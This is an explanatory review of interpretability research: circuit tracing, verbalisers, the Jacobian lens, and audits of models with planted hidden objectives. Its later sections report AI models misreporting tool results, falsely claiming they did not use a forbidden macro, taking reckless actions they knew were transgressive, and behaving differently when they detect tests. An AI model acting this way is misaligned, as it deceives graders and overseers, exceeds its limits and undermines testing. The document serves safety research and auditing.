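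Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that more than one explanation fits the same network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation that lets people predict and control a network may not need to be the only one. A validator can accept this if the surviving explanations agree about every situation where the bank or hospital will use the model. If they agree only on the test cases, the validator faces the same problem as with Models A and B.

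### Matching any algorithm to any network

A more basic objection concerns the alignment, the mathematical map that researchers use to locate a value in the network. Networks often spread a value over many neurons, so the map transforms the activations to gather it in one place. Researchers copy the value there, then reverse the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task.

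The proof makes a few assumptions that are roughly true of language models. The most important is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the exact input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select new activations that lead to the right output. The algorithm's computation then happens in the map, much as the thinking behind Block's conversation machine was all done by its programmers.

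The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and researchers might never find it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". Language models with random, untrained weights could not do this task at all, but with flexible maps they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy for an algorithm that solves it.

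The usual response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the same experiment, rotations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. A validator can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. A high score there would show that the algorithm comes from the map.

Restricting the map assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have done so.

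*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations can mislead. Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" using a number neuron, which is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. Another neuron is 2 for a male subject and −2 for a female one, and it has no effect on the output. A rotation can combine the two neurons into their sum and their difference. For a singular male subject the sum is 3 and the difference is −1, and for a singular female subject the sum is −1. Copying only the sum from the female run into the male run changes the number neuron to (−1 − 1)/2 = −1, so the network writes "are". The verb changed because the copy altered the number neuron, but the test makes it look as if gender controls the verb.

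### Identical outputs from different internals

Networks can also give identical outputs but be organised very differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every possible input, and no output test could tell the two apart.

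Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same picture. One came from an open-ended search that gradually added neurons and connections without a fixed target, and the other from ordinary training to reproduce the picture. They displayed each neuron's activation as an image. The evolved network came close to representing each regularity once and reusing it, while the trained network had split the same information into disconnected pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones. Changing weights in the evolved network was much more likely to vary a meaningful aspect of the picture than changing weights in the trained network.

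This disorganisation matters little if nobody will change the network, but it could matter a great deal if someone trains it further or tries to correct one fault. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models are disorganised in the same way, but their evidence comes from very small networks.

In November 2026, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much evidence a claim about a network's internals requires. Let *D* be the average information per experiment that separates the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. To support the claim with an error rate of at most α, a tester needs on average at least

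ln(1/α) / *D*

experiments. With α = 0.05 and *D* = 0.01, that is about 300. If *D* is zero, no number of experiments is enough. He and colleagues built two such networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs were statistically identical at the moment of testing. Input–output tests could never distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

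They also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All were 100 per cent accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

He and colleagues then tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of them. A typical claim is that some set of at most two attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carries the answer to a question. Such a claim avoids the problem Méloux and colleagues raised, because the set need not be unique. It is also much less than a full algorithm, since it identifies which heads carry the answer but not how they compute it.

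Circuits in language models raise further difficulties. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components vary little between examples, but they are also similar across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

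### The largest networks explained completely

Which network is the largest to be fully explained depends on what counts as a complete explanation. In the modular-addition network, a short formula explains 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and ablations support the formula. If that counts as complete, the largest fully explained network discussed here has about 227,000 parameters. The parameter count overstates the achievement, because most of those parameters serve one repetitive pattern.

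*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), comes with a stricter standard. ARC wants to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights, without running examples. It also counts the surprising facts about the weights that the deduction must assume. By this standard, a network is fully understood only if that count is no higher than the amount of selection that training needed to find the weights.

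ARC spent most of its effort on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two, a network with 10 parameters makes about one mistake in 13,000, and ARC could derive that rate from the weights. For lists of three, a network with 32 parameters is right 98.5 per cent of the time. This is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands, and ARC used that understanding to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

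For lists of ten, the network has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others had too many strong connections to separate. After ARC published the network in January 2026, outside researchers described more of its behaviour, but nobody appears to have met ARC's standard.

Researchers have explained important parts of other networks. For example, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by extending possible routes until they reach a target or an obstacle and then choosing between them.

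The researchers on these projects did not report how many hours they spent. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis, which covered one simple task, took "significant amounts of manual effort". Several ARC researchers and collaborators worked on the second-largest-number networks but could not fully explain the one with 432 parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 770,000 times as many as the modular-addition network.

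## Tracing computation inside large language models

Researchers cannot fully explain a commercial language model, so they try to explain one answer at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed attempt in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

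### Finding features with a sparse dictionary

Neurons are the obvious units to study, but a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In a network with two neurons, for example, the pattern for "bridge" could be (1, 0), "loan" could be (−0.5, 0.87) and "fever" could be (−0.5, −0.87). Loans and fevers would then have the same effect on the first neuron, so nobody could tell them apart by watching it.

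A sparse dictionary is a long list of such patterns, or features, chosen so that a few at a time are enough to rebuild the network's activations. Suppose a sentence about a loan for a bridge produces (0.5, 0.87). One "bridge" plus one "loan" gives these numbers, but so do two of each plus one "fever", because one of each pattern adds up to zero. Training chooses between such accounts by minimising

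reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Here the penalty favours the account with two features. It builds in the assumption that a network uses few concepts at once, which is plausible but which the training cannot confirm.

Ameisen and colleagues use a kind of dictionary called a transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had applied to circuits in 2024. A transcoder is trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

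### From features to an attribution graph

Swapping the feed-forward layers for the transcoder's features produces a replacement model. The researchers tested one built from an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the result. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

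The copy is too inaccurate to explain individual answers, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a layer's output, and they copy the original model's attention and hold it fixed. The corrected copy's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

The next step is to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of this corrected version influence each other. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The procedure is as follows:

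1. Make a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely answer.
2. Calculate how much each node contributes to each later one, by multiplying the source's activation by the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards "say Austin", it would contribute 1.5. Because attention is fixed, a feature's total input is just the sum of these contributions.
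3. Delete the nodes and connections that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about a fifth of the explained behaviour.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand.

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin". Haiku therefore appears to infer the state and use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

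The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model's output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento".

This test resembles the interchange test used on small networks but is easier to pass. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try the change at several layers, and report the layer with the largest effect. They can also strengthen the change until the answer flips. The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step about the state, but it does not confirm the finer detail in the graph.

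### What the replacement leaves unexplained

Error terms have no interpretation, and the graph does not show what produces them. In the Haiku dictionary, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In an example from the 18-layer model, about 61 per cent of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. The problem is worse with unusual inputs. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.

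The method also takes attention as given, so it can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows a "B", but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Later graphs can show which features cause one position to attend to another, although much about attention remains unexplained.

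Sometimes a model's behavior depends on a feature staying off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default until a familiar name suppresses them. An ordinary graph contains only active features, so it would omit the suppressed ones that explain why the model invented an answer. Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

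Researchers measured how closely the graphs match the original model in two ways. First, they compared a graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another with the effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked every effect correctly. Second, they made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

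Cross-layer features may encourage false explanations. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, they could represent a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same answers, and the penalty on active features favored this representation. This is a serious fault for validation, because the intermediate steps are the part that can be checked against domain theory.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

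Arithmetic is useful for comparing a model with domain theory because addition has an agreed standard method. To add 36 and 59, children learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a different route. One path estimates the total, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, and a feature for a 6 plus a 9 produces "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

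Like people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits, but it doesn't carry. The school method is exact at every step, whereas the model's method works only if its rough estimate is close enough. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85 instead. A graph of one sum doesn't show how often the estimate is that far off, so anyone who needed reliable addition would still have to test many sums.

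When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described a correct method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition through a separate process.

The model used the last-digit feature much more widely than in the original sum. For example, the feature was active in a citation to the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, where the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles a 9 plus a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence of a real adding mechanism than the original sum, because the model used the feature without being asked to add.

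Other researchers started from how language models represent numbers and found a version of the Clock method seen in the modular-addition networks. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show the same process at high and low precision, though a few important features don't fit. The two descriptions may be compatible, but they show how much an explanation depends on the tool used to produce it.

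### A diagnosis the model did not write down

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

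That is a good question if the doctor suspects preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word was not in the prompt and the model had not yet written it. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. Doctors would recognise this order, since high blood pressure in the second half of pregnancy is the core of the diagnosis. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the condition, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine, the model's two most likely answers.

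Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease, which a doctor might also consider, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's preferred question changed to one about reduced appetite, which fits gallbladder or bile-duct disease. The intermediate diagnosis therefore seems to have determined the question. Judged by the three parts of domain theory, the model used proper factors, used them in the right direction, and followed something close to the accepted line of reasoning.

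Other cases were less clear. In one, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swelling and breathlessness, as they should. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also promoted the answer "chest pain", though they received only weak input from his symptoms. The model's written rationale was orderly and would have satisfied most readers, but the researchers could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against the other.

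All of these were textbook cases, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that they don't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. These cases do show that the comparison a validator wants is possible in a commercial model, at least for one token of one answer.

### Coverage and cost

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they believe that even in these they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

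A trained person can often spot the main mechanism in a graph in less than ten minutes and understand the graph overall in one to two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. It expected that longer reasoning would require a better method and a better way to interpret the results, perhaps with help from AI. The work also requires training a dictionary first, which is expensive for a large model.

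Each graph explains one token. At an hour and a half per graph, tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Nobody would trace every token, since many are trivial. But a bank explaining 10,000 loan decisions would need 15,000 hours even with one graph per decision, and at the same success rate, about 7,500 of the decisions would remain unexplained.

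Researchers can also simplify a graph, but this makes it less complete. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which roughly means that 87 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes came from features rather than error terms. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes, few enough for a person to study, lowered the score to 0.70.

Tracing also requires the model's weights, so only the developer can trace a closed frontier system, whereas anyone with access to the model can run the input tests. Outsiders work on models with published weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing graphs of these models, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. In November 2026 Neuronpedia added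 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations contributed by its community.

### Describing internal states in words

Newer methods give less detail than a graph but require less human effort. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English.

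The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt numbers come close to the real ones. The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

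The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text leaves out a good part of what is in the activations.

The score can be high even if the English is false, because the two copies could develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries the information. The researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French, and the score fell only slightly each time. This is evidence against such a code.

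A bigger problem is that the verbaliser makes false claims about the text the model has just read, and training does not reduce the rate. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Its claims are more often right when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur at several tokens rather than appearing once. Readers can catch errors about the passage by checking the text, but that does not work for a claim that the model suspects something.

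The verbaliser may also infer the model's state from the subject matter. Before the main training, the researchers taught it to summarise the text that led up to each activation, so it starts out good at guessing about text. The best evidence that it does more than guess comes from editing its words. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while hidden instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model at a single token. Odd answers became more common, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

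Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme before it starts the line, and the verbaliser's text suggested that Opus 4.6 had picked "rabbit" in the same way. Editing that text to be about a mouse changed the rhyme only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), ranks words by how disposed a model is to say them at some point, whether or not it does. For each layer, Anthropic's researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes from that point on, averaged over a thousand prompts. Multiplying a set of activations by this average effect gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" ranked high during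 the count, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the basic lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The lens is easier to check than the paragraphs, because it uses a fixed calculation rather than a second model that could invent things. In *J-Space*, an outside writer reproduced a small example on an open model.

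In one of the lens's examples relevant to scientific models, Sonnet 4.5 was given the raw sequence of a protein as a string of letters, and its internal readings included words for the protein's biological function. Biologists have catalogued the functions of many proteins, so they can check whether such a reading is correct. They had no such check when Goodfire's Alzheimer's network turned out to rely on fragment length. But the reading shows only that the model recognised the function. The model might have used a chemically meaningful part of the sequence or memorised the whole string. The weather studies described earlier, by contrast, tested the models' forecasts against physics but did not identify the features behind them.

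AI systems also do more of the interpreting. Language models now grade how well a feature's label fits and judge whether the verbaliser's claims are true, though they make some errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbaliser to an AI agent and asked it to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The agent found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools did. Anthropic's interpretability team is trying to summarise longer stretches of text at once. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes dictionaries trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation, though the team asks readers to treat such results as preliminary.

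### Internal evidence in release assessments

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's system cards give the most detailed accounts of evidence from inside the model and show what this evidence has contributed so far.

The clearest success came during the assessment of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on five such conversations. Its text mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the references to Russian began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into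 English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the explanation did not depend on trusting the verbaliser.

The same assessment examined a case of misreporting. A user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. A check of the number alone would have found no error. According to both the verbaliser and an attribution graph, the model had worked out its own answer while reading the question, and that answer outweighed the tool's. The verbaliser's text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive. That distinction depends heavily on where a few words appear in the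 verbaliser's text, which is often wrong in its details.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a wide-ranging alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an independent digest of the card, lists features from a sparse dictionary trained about two-thirds of the way through the network, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". In one training example, the task forbade macros, but the model used one and set a variable stating that it had not. Its written reasoning contained nothing about this, but the verbaliser described an attempt to mislead whoever graded the work.

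*Section 4a*, another part of the digest, reports that such signs were common. Features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something it should not, even when its written reasoning contained no hint of this. Anthropic still found no coherent misaligned goals. A feature that researchers label "concealment" is active on passages about concealment, so it could also be active because the situation involves concealment, without the model intending to conceal anything.

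In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that internal analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Counting bad actions could not have revealed this awareness, since an accident and a knowing violation look alike from outside. Anthropic released the model despite this finding, and in a correction to the card it gave the alignment risk as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026).

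Anthropic raised that rating to "low" for the next version, 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was therefore based on behaviour rather than internal evidence. No developer appears to have said publicly that internal evidence alone delayed or cancelled a release. The main documented use of internal evidence has been to diagnose faults that other tests had already found.

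Internal evidence has also changed how much weight the other tests deserve. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts and counted a transcript as test-aware if the verbaliser's text for any of them referred to an evaluation. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that 26 per cent of problems on a well-known coding benchmark met this criterion, compared with under 1 per cent of conversations with real users. The model hardly ever mentioned this suspicion. Researchers using the Jacobian lens removed the internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" during tests, and the model then sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before.

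Other developers may come to need such methods because written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The card also acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

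### How far interpretability can go

Researchers disagree about whether these methods will ever be good enough to certify a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models, within five to ten years.

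Amodei's main reason for inspecting a model's internals is that behavioural tests cannot settle the cases that matter most. A deceptive model would behave well when it expected a test, so questioning it is a little like asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. Inspection might reveal what its behaviour hides. He also points to rapid progress, since a year earlier nobody could trace a model's steps or identify millions of concepts inside it. He thinks even partial success is valuable because each advance makes some problems easier to find. The work is still far from complete by his own figures, as Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small one may contain a billion concepts or more.

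In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower problems where it can measure progress. Researchers choose a proxy task, a test whose result stands in for a real safety goal, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning and training a probe. They design something more complicated only if those fail.

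Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier worked out how the modular-addition network computes its sums. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's attempts to stop a Claude model from recognising tests, where adding a fixed pattern to the activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says networks are too messy for anyone to understand well enough to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda says in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he once held the more hopeful position.

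Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will stop the field from learning what it most needs to know. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a method for understanding a model has overhead that a simple output-based method does not. If researchers judge both by the same score, the projects that survive will be those that improve it, whether or not they explain anything. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton could not have said in advance what a theory of motion would be good for. DeepMind's team allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then checking the result on a proxy task.

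The two camps disagree less about present methods than about future ones. Lindsey and colleagues, who are in the hopeful camp, write that their method would very likely miss an important safety problem, and that a clean result should reduce suspicion only modestly. For example, suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault, and inspection finds 25 per cent of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the chance of a fault is still about 7.7 per cent. If inspection found 95 per cent of faults, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

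A method that usually misses faults can still be worth using to look for them, because researchers can confirm whatever it finds by other means, as they did with the mistranslated training data. But to declare a model free of faults, they need to know what share of faults the method finds, and nobody can measure that share on an ordinary model, whose faults are unknown.

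## Tests with planted flaws: do the checks find bad reasoning?

Researchers can estimate what share of defects a method finds by planting defects in models. They train a model to have a known defect, give it to testers who do not know what the defect is, and count how often the testers find it. The test also needs sound models, because a tester who called every model defective would catch every defective one. The detection rate is the share of defective models that testers catch, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that they wrongly call defective. Researchers call a model built for such a test a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

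Researchers first have to confirm that the model uses the planted cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with a "spurious score". They added the cue to images that a classifier had put in other classes and recorded how often it switched to the class paired with the cue. They counted a classifier as defective if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1. With the postcode as the cue, the invented bank's Model B would score 1 and Model A 0.

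### Cues that the tester does not suspect

The researchers planted three cues: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They tested three kinds of explanation on classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that influenced the answer. Concept tests measure how far the answer depends on a property the tester names, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

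Heat maps helped a tester who already suspected the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps from defective classifiers resembled an ideal map of the tag alone (similarity 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is identical). But maps from sound classifiers, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a tester could easily have judged a sound classifier defective. No heat map reliably revealed the blur. Concept tests raised fewer false alarms, but they cover only the concepts someone thinks to name, and they detected the blur poorly even when the tester named it.

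The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about spurious cues, people who saw no explanation gave the defective classifier a median rating of 4. The median was 3 for each of the three kinds of explanation, which is slightly more cautious but not a rejection. People who saw influential training images gave the sound classifier the same median of 3. When the researchers warned people what to look for, only the group that saw concept tests rated the defective classifier below the midpoint, with a median of 2.

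These results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern older tools and image classifiers. They were already open to dispute in 2022, when *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* proposed a different way to score explanations and argued that some explanations may detect cues the tester does not know about.

Newer methods are better at detecting planted flaws. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a planted shortcut at eleven strengths, from absent to always present. The importance its method gave to real concepts tracked each classifier's reliance on the shortcut (correlations of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes). A tester could therefore notice that a classifier relies too little on real concepts without knowing what it relies on instead, but would probably need a clean classifier for comparison.

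*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for listing, in words, the sounds a classifier may be using as shortcuts. The method silences short stretches of a recording to see which ones affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the most influential tenth. Six audio models describe these stretches, and a language model picks out sounds that recur in the descriptions. A sound stays on the list if at least three of the six sets of descriptions support it.

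Bolaños and colleagues trained five classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five learned to rely on the second sound. The method named that sound for three of these four, but for the other it described wind only as a "continuous sound". It named no planted sound for five clean classifiers. However, its list for the clean applause classifier included "beep" and "explosion", which an auditor would have had to investigate. The researchers scored the lists against the sounds they had planted, which is easier than picking out the suspicious item without knowing the answer.

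### A language model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to keep this aim secret. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

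Three teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse dictionaries, prompts designed to draw out concealed behaviour, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. Since that team lacked both the weights and the data, the exercise does not show which mattered more. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate.

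Human teams cannot replay the game once they know the answer, but an automated investigator can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one, a language model with tools for chatting with the model under investigation, searching its training data and reading its internals. Under realistic conditions it solved the same game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to stick to its first hypothesis, so the developers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both the tools for reading the model's internals and the search of its training data were key to success. These figures may overstate the investigator's ability, because Anthropic had developed it on the game used for the test.

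A second Anthropic agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench and its 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark and gives better estimates. The researchers planted 14 kinds of flaw in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The flaws include flattering the user, inventing citations, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hard-coded answers to programming tests as real solutions. The researchers planted each flaw using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total.

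The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | A second model writes many passages for the suspect to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
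| User sampling with a helper | The suspect writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The suspect continues many replies that the second model has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | Another automated tester reports on its own conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a pattern to the activations that should make the suspect more honest | 22.3% |

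The three best tools only question the model. Their advantage comes largely from the helper, because without it they scored no better than ordinary chat. The five tools that read or change the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by more than three points on models with the stronger training.

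How the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Finding evidence and using it

An internal tool can reveal a flaw that the auditor fails to recognise. In a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, a sparse dictionary showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of another model described it growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

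When the auditor did follow the evidence, it could help a lot. The auditor exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse dictionary, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It exposed the bias in 15 runs with each of two question-only tools.

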